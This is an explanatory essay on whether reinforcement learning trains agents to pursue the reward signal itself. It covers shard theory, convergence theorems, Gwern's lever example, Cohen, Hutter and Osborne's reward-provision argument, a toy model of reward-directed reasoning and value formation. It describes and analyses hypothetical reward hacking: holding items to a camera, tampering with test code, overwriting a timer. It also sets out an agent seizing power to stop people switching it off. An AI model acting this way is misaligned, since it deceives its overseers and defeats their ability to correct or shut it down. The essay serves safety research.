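Udell's evidence is that most people never take heroin, even though they know it strongly activates their reward circuitry. He says this makes no sense if people try to maximise reward, whereas shard theory easily explains it by saying that people foresee a strong new desire for heroin crowding out everything else they care about. But someone who wanted as much reward as possible over a lifetime would also have reason to avoid a drug that brings withdrawal, illness and early death. The example does show that people can know about a large reward without pursuing it.

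Critics have also questioned whether people learn their values this way. Political attitudes, for example, are partly heritable, which suggests that genes do more than set up a simple reward system. Turner answered that mathematical ability is probably heritable too, though the genome is unlikely to encode mathematics. Genes could affect how a brain region learns, or how well, without specifying what it learns.

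Udell himself thought that shard theory would probably not work out. He points out that it does not explain well why people get better with age at recognising their past mistakes, sometimes years later, when the inborn circuitry that assigns credit should not improve. A sympathetic reviewer objected that, when applied to policy gradient training, the term "shard" is so broad that it is hard to derive a falsifiable prediction. Turner has conceded that calling the idea a theory may have been a mistake. It is safer to treat shard theory as a description of how outcome-directed values could form than as evidence that they do.

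### Doesn't training select for agents that want reward?

Turner argues that we can't conclude that agents will want reward just because training keeps whatever earns a high reward. Evolution selected organisms for how well they spread their genes, so the same reasoning would imply that people make this their overriding aim, which they don't. One commenter on the essay was unconvinced, saying that people do seem to have a fairly strong desire for healthy grandchildren and that further selection would probably strengthen it. If so, evolution has given people desires that partly match what it selected for.

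Turner's second reply is stronger. Suppose an agent gets a reward if and only if it reaches the goal in a maze, and the goal is the only red object there. Selecting for reward then selects equally strongly for reaching the goal and for reaching red things. The agent will get the same reward, and therefore the same credit, whether it wants reward, the goal, or red things.

However, the same commenter argued that this "if and only if" condition fails in ordinary training, where reward and task success diverge unless developers take extraordinary pains to prevent it. When they diverge, an agent that understands its situation and chooses the actions it expects to earn reward will earn more than one that only tries to complete the task. The trainer who sometimes overlooks a can creates this kind of gap, and in the three-pattern model it was enough for the reward-directed pattern to take over eventually.

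In response, Turner pointed out that an agent can only learn from what it tries, and that a clever agent may refuse to try some things. He imagined an agent that has earned a reward of 1 for each raspberry and comes to a maze with a blueberry worth 100. The agent foresees that eating the blueberry would make it seek blueberries and get fewer raspberries, so it stays out of the maze, and training never reinforces going for the blueberry. Another commenter objected that an agent able to predict these updates could also predict the reward, and would go and get it.

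That objection depends on the agent choosing by predicted reward, while Turner assumes that it chooses by predicted raspberries. Neither assumption can settle the dispute, which is about what the agent chooses by. But Turner's example supports his view only where the extra reward requires a visible detour, such as entering a maze. A robot that is tidying honestly could happen to discover that holding a can up to the camera makes the trainer less likely to overlook it, and the update would then reinforce holding cans up.

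*Reward is the optimization target (of capabilities researchers)*, a 2023 post, observes that the researchers who design learning algorithms also select for reward. They are trying to build systems that maximise it, so they discard methods that score badly and refine those that score well. One reader replied that this pressure is probably too weak to produce policies that care about reward.

The same post illustrates how an agent could pursue a high score without valuing it. Alien scientists hold a person captive and train them to predict alien text. After each wrong answer, the aliens operate on the person's brain to make the right answer more likely. When an instructor leaves the answer key in view, the captive copies from it, perhaps with a few deliberate mistakes, and the aliens conclude that their training has worked. The captive doesn't value high scores and only wants the surgery to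 stop. A commenter noted that the analogy is limited because the captive had values before training, whereas a new network has none.

### Convergence theorems

The mathematics of reinforcement learning includes theorems that appear to guarantee reward-maximising agents. They state conditions under which an algorithm is certain to reach the policy with the highest possible reward. Turner discusses value iteration, an algorithm that keeps a table with an estimated value for every situation and repeatedly recalculates each entry as

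value of a situation = highest, over all actions, of (immediate reward + discount × value of the next situation)

The discount is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose it is 0.9, and the robot can get a reward of 1 per step forever by tidying. Tidying is then worth 1 + 0.9 + 0.81 + ..., or 10. Suppose a button ten steps away gives a reward of 100 and ends the episode. The entry for the spot beside the button becomes 100 at the first recalculation, the entry one step back becomes 90 at the next, and the entry ten steps back eventually becomes about 35. Because 35 is more than 10, a robot following the finished table goes to the button, even though it has never been there.

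In Turner's version, if the theorem applied to people, their learning algorithms would eventually send them across the world to take cocaine. It doesn't apply because value iteration considers every action in every situation, while real agents learn only from the small part of the world they visit. They can't safely explore everything, since a robot that tried every action at least once would soon drive off a staircase.

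An agent could still seek reward without the guarantee. For example, a robot that has learned about buttons in one room might work out what a button does in another without trying it. Even when a theorem does hold, it only describes which actions the agent ends up taking. A look-up table could produce the same actions, so the theorem doesn't establish what the agent values.

### Gwern's levers

Turner added a note to his essay on 18 September 2023, limiting its claim to model-free policy gradient methods such as PPO and REINFORCE. These methods adjust the policy directly, without giving the agent an explicit model of its environment to plan with. The claim may not hold for an agent that searches through possible futures for the one with the most reward. The pseudonymous writer Gwern argues that the claim fails even for model-free methods, because they can produce a policy that itself optimises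 for reward inside the network.

Gwern's example uses two levers, one that gives a reward of 1 and one that gives nothing. A simple network with no memory learns to pull the left lever because that one gives the reward. If the engineers stop the training and swap the rewards, it keeps pulling the left lever. Gwern agrees that this network is not trying to get reward. Next, the engineers train a network that has a memory and receives its past rewards as input, and they swap the levers' rewards many times during training. When they freeze its weights and swap the rewards again, it pulls the wrong lever perhaps five times, gets nothing and switches. Since its weights are fixed, the adjustment must come from a learned procedure for finding whichever lever gives the reward.

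This undermines the maze argument, because the network here must track reward to succeed, whereas the maze network didn't need to compute anything about reward. The trash robot would be in the same position if it could read the number in the file and the trainer rewarded cans on some days and bottles on others without telling it which. A robot that valued only cans would do badly, while one that watched the number and adjusted what it collected would do well.

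It is less clear that the lever-pulling network is reward-directed. The payout is the only thing at stake in the game, so reward and outcome are the same thing. A robot that reads the number might be using it as evidence of which kind of trash to collect, just as a shop assistant might watch the till to learn what customers want. Telling whether the robot values the number itself would require Turner's behavioural test. Gwern's example shows that policy gradients can build a procedure that tracks reward, a possibility that Turner's account of the trash robot leaves out.

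### What pretraining changes

Language models begin reinforcement learning after *pretraining*, in which they learn to predict an enormous amount of text, including discussions of rewards, graders and AI systems that seek rewards. Turner noted in 2022 that he had not analysed this case, and in 2025 he withdrew one of his arguments because of it.

In the argument he later withdrew, Turner reasoned that reward strengthens the thinking that leads to it, so reward-seeking would have to appear early in training to become a system's main goal. He assumed that a system knows nothing about reward at that stage, and concluded that it acquires other values first. In a 2025 note, he dropped that assumption for language models, which have a concept of reward before the first update. He had been picturing a robot that learns from scratch, and thinking of people, who come to value their friends long before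 they hear about the brain's reward system. He also amended his answer about the blue room, saying that training on human ratings may well reinforce thoughts about reward.

The first premise still holds, and it supports the opposite conclusion for a model that is already thinking about its grader when it succeeds. But a model can have a concept without using it to make decisions. For example, a language model has a concept of photosynthesis that it doesn't use when it fixes a bug. In the three-pattern model, pretraining raises the starting probability of reward-directed thinking above zero but doesn't determine how high it is.

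Turner gives two more reasons why he now considers reward optimisation more likely than he did in 2022. Models may have absorbed the stereotype that clever AIs always chase reward from their training text, and may act it out once they see themselves as clever AIs. He also thinks developers could easily make a model prioritise reward, perhaps just by telling it to.

He still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning will not spontaneously produce a reward optimiser. To prove him wrong, a published result would have to show a system choosing a higher reward signal over doing the task when it cannot have both, more than 70% of the time and across varied tasks. The behaviour would have to come from standard training, without instructions or examples that taught it, and the system would have to try to influence the signal itself. This test is demanding enough that a model could have thoroughly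 reward-directed values and still not meet it, for example if it chose every answer by guessing what its grader would reward but never interfered with the grading.

### Which outcome?

Even if Turner is right about the reward signal, the robot may not value trash in the bin. One commenter on the 2025 note thinks that OpenAI's o3 model in some sense wants to "solve the task", and that its idea of the task sometimes includes tampering with the code that tests its work. That idea of the task is closer to what earns reward than to what the user intended. Another commenter mentioned a system that was told to speed up a function and overwrote the timer to read zero. A third replied that the timer is an input to the reward calculation, much like a camera, which places it partway along the chain from the outcome to the reward.

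Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* (2026) argues that anyone who finds reward-seekers plausible should also take seriously several similar motivations, which are about as likely and carry different risks. Turner's reasoning counts against values that attach to the reward number or the weight update, at the far end of the chain. It helps much less in deciding whether a robot would value the trash or the camera picture, since the robot may be thinking about either when it succeeds.

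### When the argument goes through

Turner's argument requires that, when the network starts to succeed, concepts of the task are guiding its actions and concepts of reward are absent or have little influence. A robot that starts from random weights will usually meet this condition. Developers would have to measure whether a pretrained language model does.

Reward must also match the outcome closely throughout training, or training must end before the discrepancies have much effect. The agent must not find the button by chance while it is still naive. If the agent can observe its reward, the trainer must not keep changing what gets rewarded, because this would favour a policy that tracks the reward over one that values any particular outcome.

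Training on a wide range of tasks may also weaken the argument. Turner acknowledges that a thought about exits helps only in mazes, whereas a thought about reward could help with both mazes and sonnets, and so be reinforced in both. He adds that training on many tasks selects just as strongly for agents that simply do the rewarded activities. An agent that valued solving whatever problem it faced would have the same advantage as one that valued reward.

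The claim that an agent will actively refuse to press the button requires two further assumptions. The agent must foresee how pressing it would change its values, and it must care more about future outcomes than about reward, if it also values reward. An outcome-directed robot without this foresight merely lacks a motive to press the button, and a single accidental press could start to create one.

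## Why might learned values attach to the reward?

Turner's argument works for a network that starts to succeed at its task before reward has any influence on its decisions. Two other arguments describe how reward could gain that influence. One is about an agent that has to infer its task from its rewards. The other is about training on many different tasks, which may have little in common except that a grader scores them all.

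### The box and the camera

The argument about an agent working out its task comes from *Advanced Artificial Agents Intervene in the Provision of Reward*, a 2022 paper by Michael Cohen, Marcus Hutter and Michael Osborne. Cohen explains it step by step in *Michael Cohen on Input Tampering in Advanced RL Agents*, an interview on the podcast Hear This Idea.

He first sets aside the difficulty of measuring how well things are going by imagining a magic box. The box displays a number between 0 and 1 that always correctly reports how good the world is, as a fraction of how good it could be. Engineers want an AI agent to raise this number. They point a camera at the box, run a program that reads the digits, and send the result to the agent as its reward. Nobody can write the agent a complete model of the real world, so it has to learn from experience which actions raise its reward.

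At least two hypotheses about the agent's reward fit everything it has observed. The *distal* hypothesis is that the reward equals the number on the box. The *proximal* hypothesis is that the reward equals the number the camera records, which is closer to the agent's own computation. The agent's past data can't distinguish the two hypotheses because the numbers have always matched.

The agent can test the two hypotheses by holding a paper with a 1 written on it in front of the camera. Its reward is then 1 regardless of what the box displays, which refutes the distal hypothesis. No experiment could give the opposite result, because every number reaches the agent through the camera. After this test, an agent that wants reward has a reason to control what the camera sees, and improving the world is only one way to do that.

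The engineers might try to teach the agent that the paper doesn't count by holding it up themselves and pressing a button to mark those rewards as invalid. But these examples also fit an amended proximal hypothesis, that the reward is whatever the camera sees while nobody is pressing the button. Cohen thinks engineers might be able to make the proximal hypothesis so complicated in this way that the agent would never consider it, and he would like researchers to find out whether this is realistic.

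*Environmental goals*, an online article, describes the same ambiguity using an agent that gets a reward signal when there is an apricot on a plate. The designers intend putting a real apricot on the plate to be the only effective way to produce the signal. A sufficiently capable agent would have other ways to produce it, so the signal would no longer guarantee an apricot.

### What the argument assumes

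The argument has six assumptions about very advanced agents. Cohen accepts that some agents would not satisfy all of them.

| | Assumption | How a trained policy might fail it |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | The agent forms hypotheses about the source of its reward at least as well as a person would | It does a narrow task well without representing reward |
| 2 | It plans rationally under uncertainty and understands the value of information | It follows habits, or avoids anything it has not tried before |
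| 3 | It has no overwhelming initial bias towards the distal hypothesis | Its world is so simple that the proximal hypothesis seems absurdly complicated |
| 4 | It can test the hypotheses cheaply | It cares only about the next few rewards, or never observes its reward |
| 5 | With a wide enough range of actions, it can probably take lasting control of its reward | Its actions have too little effect on the outside world |
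| 6 | It can probably beat less capable agents in any contest that it is possible to win | It is not advanced enough |

Under assumptions 1 to 4, the agent tests the two hypotheses and settles on the proximal one. Assumptions 5 and 6 make this dangerous to people. If the agent only held up a sheet of paper, people would soon switch it off, so an agent that cares about its rewards over many years would do better to gain enough power to stop them. Cohen doubts that less capable agents would try this, because they would expect people to notice and intervene.

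A made-up example shows how assumptions 2, 3 and 4 interact. Suppose an agent must give up one unit of reward to run a test, and confirming the proximal hypothesis would let it get an extra 0.2 on every later step. If the agent gives that hypothesis a probability of 0.1, the test is worthwhile when more than 50 steps remain, since 0.1 × 0.2 × 50 = 1. At a probability of one in a billion, more than 5 billion steps must remain.

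Cohen thinks a program that only plays chess would probably give the proximal hypothesis a tiny probability. The idea that reward comes from winning is far simpler than the idea that a computer on a planet simulates the chess game and issues a reward that someone could alter. The more complicated idea would also be hard for a program that can only move pieces to test. But a robot that works among cameras and computers has to model them anyway, so the idea that one of them determines its reward adds little complexity.

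The trash robot fails assumption 4 for a more basic reason. Cohen's agent observes its rewards and keeps learning from them, but the robot's network never receives the number in the file. If an update reinforced a trick such as holding cans up to the camera, the robot would have no direct way to find out that the trick had been rewarded. It could therefore learn the trick without forming any hypothesis about reward.

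Cohen replies that an agent can't do some tasks well unless it receives information about its goal along the way. He imagines an agent that plays a long series of unfamiliar video games, with 50 attempts at each. To do well, it must spend the first few attempts finding out what raises the score and then use what it has learned. Gwern's lever-pulling network faced a simple version of this problem. Cohen counts any observation as reward if the agent treats it as evidence about its goal. A user telling a chatbot "perfect, that's great" could count. The chatbot might then try to cause that remark, or to interfere with the microphone that picks it up.

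### Does the agent want reward in the first place?

Cohen's idealised agent always chooses the actions it expects to earn the most reward and is uncertain only about where reward comes from. Turner doubts that training produces an agent like this, so the argument needs a reason to think a trained network would choose its actions this way.

Cohen mainly argues that a system is unlikely to become far better than any person at getting reward, across many settings, without trying to get it. He also thinks the disagreement is partly about words. He might describe a program as completely convinced that reward comes from winning at chess, while someone else might say that it just wants to win at chess. Cohen considers both to be descriptions of the same program, but he prefers his own because it makes clear how strong a bias the program needs to ignore every other possible source of reward.

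Cohen expects highly capable agents to lack such a bias. For example, an agent might learn a game in which the star it has to reach is always on the right. When the star appears on the left, a competent agent should try one of the two possible goals, reaching the star or going right, see whether it earns reward, and adjust. He thinks an agent that wouldn't do this would be less capable in general.

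However, an agent could be biased towards the task without holding a mistaken belief. It could understand exactly how its reward works and still prefer a clean floor, just as some people know what heroin does to their reward circuitry and never take it. Under Assumption 1, the agent will be good at forming hypotheses, but this doesn't establish what it will want.

Cohen responds that an agent's deeper reasons don't matter if it does maximise its score. This is reasonable for predicting how the agent will play a game. But suppose two players both chase points, one because she is competitive and the other because he wants the number to be high. If someone offers to type any score into the machine for them, only the second player has an obvious reason to accept.

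Cohen also disputes the comparison with evolution, which Turner uses to show that selecting for something need not produce creatures that want it. Evolution selects only on lives that organisms have lived, so it hasn't had time to adapt people to sperm banks. A training algorithm with a model of the world can also train a policy on imagined situations. It could therefore correct the policy for situations in which doing the task and getting the reward call for different actions, even if these were rare in real training. This would favour behaviour that earns reward in a wider range of situations, although several motives could still produce that behaviour.

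### What many tasks have in common

The second argument applies even if the agent never observes its reward. A robot that only tidies can benefit equally from thinking about bins or about what its trainer will reward. If it also learns to cook and answer letters, thinking about bins will help with only one of its three tasks, while thinking about what the trainer will reward might help with all three.

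Redwood Research notes that reward-seeking is also a simple goal that requires no extra instrumental reasoning. An agent that wanted something unrelated to its training would first have to work out that earning reward now would help it get that thing later.

*Physics of RL* (2026) turns the argument about shared reasoning into a toy model. It divides a policy's attempts at each task into those in which the policy reasons about getting reward and those in which it doesn't. Write p for the probability of reward-directed reasoning, S for the expected reward with it, and L for the expected reward without it. Then

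expected reward = p × S + (1 − p) × L

In the essay, S is the reward-seeking skill and L is the local skill. S might be higher than L if, for example, a coding task has vague instructions and a policy that thinks about the automatic tests can guess which format the tests require.

Training changes p, S and L. The calculation for p uses its *log-odds*, the logarithm of p / (1 − p), which can rise or fall without limit while p stays between 0 and 1. The gradient of the expected reward gives

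push on the log-odds of p = p × (1 − p) × (S − L)

As in the three-pattern model, reward-directed reasoning becomes more common when it gets more reward than the alternative, but only slowly if it starts out rare. Each of the two skills also improves in proportion to how often the policy uses it, and a number called the *learnability* controls how quickly. Either skill can eventually become perfect, so the policy can master every task with or without thinking about reward.

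On a single task, reward-directed reasoning can beat local skill by starting with an advantage that local skill improves too slowly to remove, or by starting without one and improving fast enough to gain it. With several tasks, the model adds *transfer*, meaning that learning on one task causes some learning on the others. Transfer can differ among the habit of reasoning about reward, the skill of doing so effectively, and the local skills.

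### A worked illustration

The following numbers are an illustration and don't come from the essay. Suppose that on every task the policy starts with a 0.01 probability of reasoning about reward. It succeeds with probability 0.6 when it does so and 0.3 when it doesn't, and a success earns a reward of 1. The push from one task is

0.01 × 0.99 × 0.3 = 0.00297

This is very small, and the advantage behind it does not last, because the policy practises its local skill in 99 attempts out of 100 and so improves that skill much faster. If both learnabilities are 1, local skill catches up when reward-directed reasoning has grown from 1% of attempts to only about 1.01%. Local skill then pulls ahead, and reward-directed reasoning becomes less common.

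If there are 100 such tasks and half of each push transfers to every other task, each task gets its own push plus half of each of the other 99. The total is 1 + 99 × 0.5 = 50.5 times as large as a single push, or about 0.15. Whether reward-directed reasoning wins still depends on what else transfers. The table shows the equations' results when the fraction transferred is one half for everything that transfers.

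| What transfers among the 100 tasks | What happens to reward-directed reasoning |
|---|---|
| Nothing | It reaches about 1.01% of attempts, then declines |
| Only the habit of reasoning about reward | It reaches about 1.7%, then declines |
| The habit and the reward-seeking skill | It takes over |
| The habit, the reward-seeking skill and the local skill | It reaches about 1.01%, then declines, but everything happens 50.5 times faster |

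When only the habit transfers, even a push 50 times larger is not enough for it to spread before local skill catches up. With these numbers, spreading in time would take roughly 250 tasks. When the reward-seeking skill also transfers, it keeps improving, and its advantage lasts long enough for the habit to spread. But when local skill transfers just as well, all three quantities change 50.5 times faster and the outcome is the same as on a single task.

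### Rarer reasoning needs more varied training

The essay focuses on the case where reward-directed reasoning starts with an advantage and transfers well, while local skills hardly transfer. It calculates the smallest number of tasks for which reward-directed reasoning wins. The rarer the reasoning is at the start, the more tasks it needs, and the boundary is close to a straight line on a log-log plot.

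In the illustration, the initial push depends roughly on the starting probability multiplied by the number of tasks. If the starting probability falls from 0.01 to 0.001, it takes about 1,000 tasks instead of 100 to get the same push of 0.15. More varied training could therefore let a rare motive overcome the rich-get-richer effect, which would otherwise favour a more common one.

Real tasks differ in how much they resemble one another, so the essay also simulates up to 10,000 tasks as points in an abstract space, with less transfer between points that are further apart. The starting probabilities, skills and learnabilities vary from task to task. The same general pattern appears if reward-directed reasoning gives an advantage on average and transfers no worse than local skill. The essay rescales the distances between tasks to make the simulations manageable, so the exact number of tasks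 needed has little meaning. Developers can't use it to judge whether a particular training run is varied enough to produce reward-directed reasoning.

### Other skills also transfer

A commenter on the essay pointed out that arithmetic probably transfers well between tasks too, although it has nothing to do with seeking reward. Someone agreed and guessed that the same is true of most of the abstract reasoning skills developers want.

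This is a serious problem for the argument because the model counts everything except reasoning about reward as local skill, and its main result assumes that local skill hardly transfers. But reading instructions carefully, planning ahead and checking for mistakes would help a robot tidy, cook and answer letters. If these general skills transfer as well as reasoning about reward does, the last row of the table applies, and varied training gives reasoning about reward no special advantage. The argument works only if reasoning about reward transfers better than the other general skills or provides a lasting advantage that they can't.

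Reward-directed reasoning might also provide no advantage. Knowing that the trainer rewards tidying doesn't tell the robot how to grasp a can. Another commenter argued that if reward-directed reasoning always depends on local skill to complete the task, training should just improve that skill and not add the extra reasoning. The extra reasoning could be a significant disadvantage if developers penalise a model for reasoning at length.

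The same commenter noted that resource demands could also favour reward-directed reasoning, because a single method that worked well everywhere could require fewer resources than learning a separate skill for every task. The essay's model leaves out these demands. It also assumes that improving local skill doesn't help in attempts where the policy reasons about reward. If a robot's grasping skill were available in both kinds of attempt, as seems likely, reward-directed reasoning would prevail more easily than the model predicts.

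A third commenter suggested that thinking about reward could help a policy discover better strategies, even if its first attempts were poor, but also that motives specific to a task might make the best strategies for that task easier to think of. In the toy model, this is a difference in learnability, which researchers would have to measure.

The toy model is untested, and the essay warns readers not to take its details too seriously. Its author has seen language models reason about reward after ordinary training, but this alone doesn't show that varied training caused it. The essay proposes experiments with small sets of tasks on which reasoning about reward gives a language model a known advantage. Researchers would first train the language model to reason this way some of the time. They would then use reinforcement learning on one task at a time, and measure how fast the reasoning spreads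 and how much of each skill transfers to tasks left out of training. Finally, they would train on several tasks together. If the toy model is right, reasoning about reward should be able to become dominant from a lower starting probability than it could with one task.

### Which part of the reward?

A reward-directed policy might choose actions based on what the grader wants, what number the computer will store, or what will update its weights. Good work in ordinary training usually satisfies all three criteria, but the table shows how a trash robot using each one would respond when they favor different actions.

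| What the robot asks | The trainer approves, but the file records a 0 by mistake | Nobody approves, but the file records a 1 | Updates have stopped, but the trainer still scores its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| What does the grader want? | It is satisfied | It is not satisfied | It keeps seeking her approval |
| What number is stored? | It is not satisfied | It is satisfied | It keeps seeking 1s |
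| What will update my weights? | It is not satisfied, because the training program reads the file | It is satisfied if the update reinforces what it did | It has nothing to gain unless updates might resume |

Wanting a high stored number also differs from wanting reinforcement during training. If the robot succeeds every time, a reward of 1 matches the baseline and changes nothing in the network, which would satisfy a robot that wanted the number but not one that wanted reinforcement. Redwood Research's *Risk from fitness-seeking AIs* distinguishes wanting a high reward on the current episode from wanting strong reinforcement for each individual action. A robot that cared about the reward for a whole afternoon's work would willingly put down a can to open a door. A robot that cared about reinforcement for each action would also consider how the training program was likely to assign credit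 for putting the can down.

A system can want the grader's approval without caring about any physical record of it. Redwood Research's *Fail safe(r) at alignment by channeling reward-hacking into a "spillway" motivation* gives the example of a student whose teacher mistakenly records too low a grade. The student may still take pride in having done everything the teacher was looking for. It proposes giving AI systems a similar desire for a high score that developers can easily satisfy. It would be much harder to satisfy a system that wanted its current ways of thinking to influence the deployed model's behavior as much as possible.

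The two main arguments support different versions of reward-directedness. Cohen's argument suggests an agent that pursues a signal it can observe and test, such as the number it sees through the camera. That agent won't necessarily pursue signals closer to its own computation. When Hear This Idea's interviewer asked whether such an advanced agent could just alter its own code, Cohen answered that an agent already almost certain of maximum reward would have little reason to risk an untried change to its own computer.

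The argument from shared reasoning supports thinking about what the grader wants more than thinking about where the reward is stored or how the weights are updated. What the grader wants differs between tidying, cooking and writing letters, and working it out helps the policy do each task. Knowing where the computer stores the reward doesn't help the policy cook a meal, and becomes useful only if the policy can tamper with that location. Thinking about weight updates also helps only if it leads the policy back to what the grader will reward.

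These differences also affect how a model behaves after training. *Physics of RL* points out that a reward-directed model could behave well in a new situation by doing what a good grader would reward there. A model whose values attached only to the stored number would have no reason to do the task once it could write the number itself.

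## How do heuristics and a growing world model shape what is valued?

A robot can't pursue its trainer's approval, or the number in the file, until its network represents those things. By then it will usually have learned many useful habits. Thane Ruthenis's online essay *Value Formation* models how a capable planner develops inside a network that already has such habits. The model starts from assumptions similar to shard theory's, but it ends with an agent that has reasoned its way from many narrow habits to a few broad goals. Nobody has tested the model as a whole, though some experiments are relevant to individual steps.

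### From separate habits to a shared world model

At the start, the agent has only heuristics, which together do much better than chance, perhaps earning half of the available reward.

Each heuristic has to capture a fragment of how the world works. In Ruthenis's example, one circuit learns what cats look like and another learns what mice look like, but neither has access to what the other has learned. Since a cat nearby changes the chance that a mouse is nearby, an agent that pools this knowledge makes better predictions. Over time the fragments merge into a single world model that all the heuristics can use.

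An earlier essay by Ruthenis, *Convergence Towards World-Models*, explains why an agent needs so much knowledge. If an action affects the reward directly, the best action depends on only a few nearby facts. If several steps separate the action from the reward, the agent has to allow for all the other causes that can interfere at each step. A robot that earns its reward when a can drops into the bin needs to know about cans and bins. If the reward depends on whether the floor is still clean in the evening, the robot also needs to know about the children, the dog and the open window.

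The heuristics also control the same body, so they can conflict. The trash robot may need to turn left to pick up a wrapper and right to return to its charger. One heuristic can also build on another. The habit of opening the gripper near a bin doesn't need its own way of detecting a full gripper if it can respond to the habit of carrying things. Ruthenis thinks a common channel would let heuristics both resolve conflicts and respond to each other. Each heuristic sends the channel a number for how strongly it recommends its action, and these numbers determine what the agent does. The numbers need not share a scale, so a heuristic whose strength ranges from 30 to 500 will always override one that ranges from 0 to 10.

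In this model, training creates no pressure to make the heuristics readable in any other way. The channel carries the strength of the wrapper habit's recommendation but no explanation of it.

### Why training does not aim the planner at reward

Fixed habits don't work well enough in a complicated world, so training eventually builds a planner, which Ruthenis calls general-purpose search. The planner takes the world model and a target, such as "the bin is full", and looks for actions that would achieve it. It can work towards any target, and targeting reward itself would seem to get the most reward.

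The world model may not include reward yet, which would prevent training from aiming the planner at it. Stone Age people similarly had no concept of the genes that evolution was selecting. But Ruthenis thinks training would not aim the planner at reward even if the world model did include it, because a robot that planned for reward would lose the knowledge held in its habits.

For example, the robot may have a habit of approaching bottles slowly, because bottles rolled away when it rushed at them in training. If its world model doesn't include the fact that bottles roll, this knowledge exists only in the habit. A planner that took sole control and aimed at the button press would rush at bottles and earn less reward. Ruthenis assumes that training is *greedy*, meaning that it makes only small changes that each improve performance. Under this assumption, training would never give the planner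 sole control.

Training might instead aim the planner at reward and also have it learn from the habits. Ruthenis replies that the planner would need to recover all the knowledge hidden in the habits before it acted. Building a target out of reward could also take many updates, and the planner would contribute nothing until they were finished.

The habits, by contrast, already lead to reward fairly often and send signals the planner can receive. Training therefore gives the habits control over the planner. They can set its targets, steer it away from certain ideas, or override its decisions. Ruthenis sees the same three kinds of influence in people, as when pain makes someone think only about ending it, fear stops them from considering a plan, or a sudden threat makes them stagger back.

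### What is a habit for?

The planner can serve the habits better if it has a model of what they achieve. Training could make each habit separately readable to the planner, which would take many updates per habit, or it could improve the planner's general ability to infer what any habit does. Ruthenis expects this general ability to improve first.

The planner can track when each habit becomes active and imagine situations to see how the habits respond. If the wrapper habit responds to a wrapper on the floor, on a chair or in a hedge, but not to one in the bin, the planner can infer that the habit gets wrappers into bins.

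The planner is less likely to infer that the habit is for getting the button pressed, even though button presses reinforced it. The habit operates only on wrappers, grippers and bins. It controls where wrappers end up quite reliably, but it affects the button less reliably because the trainer may be looking elsewhere. The inferred goal is therefore usually a *proxy*, something earlier in the causal chain that normally leads to reward. Similarly, a chess player's skills are for winning at chess, whether the player took it up for money or for fun.

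### Merging wrappers and spills

The robot also has a habit of wiping up spills, and the planner has inferred a goal for each habit. The planner now searches for a later effect that the two goals jointly control, and finds that both keep the floor clean. "Clean floor" itself becomes a goal, about as strong as the two original goals combined. Ruthenis calls this process value compilation.

The combined strength can change what the robot does. Suppose the channel selects the strongest recommendation, and the robot sees a wrapper (strength 4) and a spill (strength 6) while its battery is low (strength 7). Before the merge, the robot goes to the charger. After the merge, the clean floor has a strength of 10, so the robot stays and cleans.

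The robot also drops the two old goals wherever they no longer serve the new one. If a wrapper is catching oil from a leaking can, the robot leaves it there, because picking it up would make the floor dirtier. If wiping up wet plaster would smear it across the room, the robot waits for it to dry and scrapes it off. It also starts sweeping up sand, which neither old goal covered. Ruthenis gives the example of a man who grew up loving expensive cars and silk pillows and later concludes that what he values is status. He would happily exchange the cars and pillows for yachts and champagne, though his younger self would not have understood why.

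When two goals have nothing obvious in common, such as a taste in fruit and a preference about comma use, the agent keeps both and weighs them by strength when making trade-offs. If one goal always overrides another, the planner can split the overridden goal back into the goals it came from. For example, a smoker who worries about his health might realise that he smokes to relax and to feel cool, and buy a stylish fidget toy to serve both goals instead.

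Whether merging produces an outcome-directed agent depends on where it stops. The rewarded habits all share at least one later effect, the reward itself. If the robot cleans, cooks and answers letters, the results may have little in common except the trainer's approval. A planner looking for a single purpose behind these tasks could settle on her approval or on the button press. Ruthenis expects the final goal to be a proxy for reward, but the merging procedure doesn't guarantee this. Ruthenis also acknowledges that the result could resemble a hedonist's desire to wirehead.

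### Why the order of merging matters

Ruthenis imagines someone who likes looking at spiders, likes reading about them, and wants to flee when one is near. In a country with few spiders, the fear is rarely active, so the person merges the other two inclinations into "I like spiders". After moving to a country full of spiders, they might revise this to "I like spiders from a distance", or suppress the fear because it conflicts with an established value. If all three inclinations had been active from the start, the person might have concluded that spiders are interesting but too frightening.

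The same could happen to a robot with a third habit, holding cans up to the camera so that the trainer doesn't overlook them. If this habit is rarely active at first, the robot may merge the other two into "clean floor" and later suppress the third as a waste of time. If all three are active from the beginning, the planner may decide that they all serve to show the trainer a clean floor. Two robots with the same habits could then end up valuing different things, depending on how often the third habit was active early on.

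An early merger of goals is harder to undo in a system that keeps learning, because the new goal gets the reinforcement that used to go to the old ones, which may fade. In a network with fixed weights, the original habits remain, and the merged goals are only a product of its current reasoning. Ruthenis suggests that a fixed-weight network could detect a bad merger, undo it and try again, so the order of mergers might matter less.

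### What the habits can reveal

*Value Formation* describes heuristics as statements that a certain action in a certain situation will correlate with higher reward. Turner objected in a comment that heuristics are "reflections of historical facts" and don't state those facts. Ruthenis suggested "evidence of historical facts" as a compromise.

The difference matters because the planner infers its purpose from the habits. A robot may have learned to grasp more readily when the radio is on only because the radio happened to be playing during its early successes. The planner would be right to conclude that music matters if this habit described what was rewarded, but if the habit is just a trace of past updates, the planner could mistake a coincidence for a purpose. It can't tell which is true just by observing the habit.

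Turner also doubted that the planner would take control away from the habits. He thought it would probably develop from machinery the habits share, such as a single routine for working out whether the other side of the room is reachable, and that the habits would keep using it as a tool. The wrapper habit might then go on favouring plans that put wrappers in bins, and valuing a clean floor might never replace it.

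Ruthenis expects an agent's habits and narrow goals to merge because conflicting habits lead the agent to work against itself, consulting habits one by one is slow, and narrow goals give little guidance in unfamiliar situations. Turner strongly disagreed that the most efficient mind would have one overall goal. An agent that values both diamonds and ice cream needs a way to trade one off against the other, but it doesn't need a common purpose behind them. Ruthenis agreed that those two values might never merge.

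Another commenter asked why a planner working for one goal would allow a merger that might later sacrifice it. Ruthenis replied that most planning addresses an immediate problem, such as escaping danger, and does nothing to protect the goal behind it. Training might also establish the tendency to merge before the planner could resist. But Ruthenis accepted that some people resist, for example by refusing to give up a moral rule for the broader principle that seems to justify it.

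### Is gradient descent greedy in this sense?

Policy gradient updates are a form of gradient descent, which changes a network's weights in small steps along a slope. They are greedy in that a small enough exact update will not lower the average reward, though the noisy updates of real training sometimes do.

A greedy process could still produce a reward-directed planner. Ruthenis rules out a switch that disconnects the habits, but an update can strengthen reward-directed planning and leave the habits in place. If giving this planning slightly more influence earns slightly more reward, a greedy process will keep increasing that influence, as it did with the reward-directed pattern in the three-pattern model.

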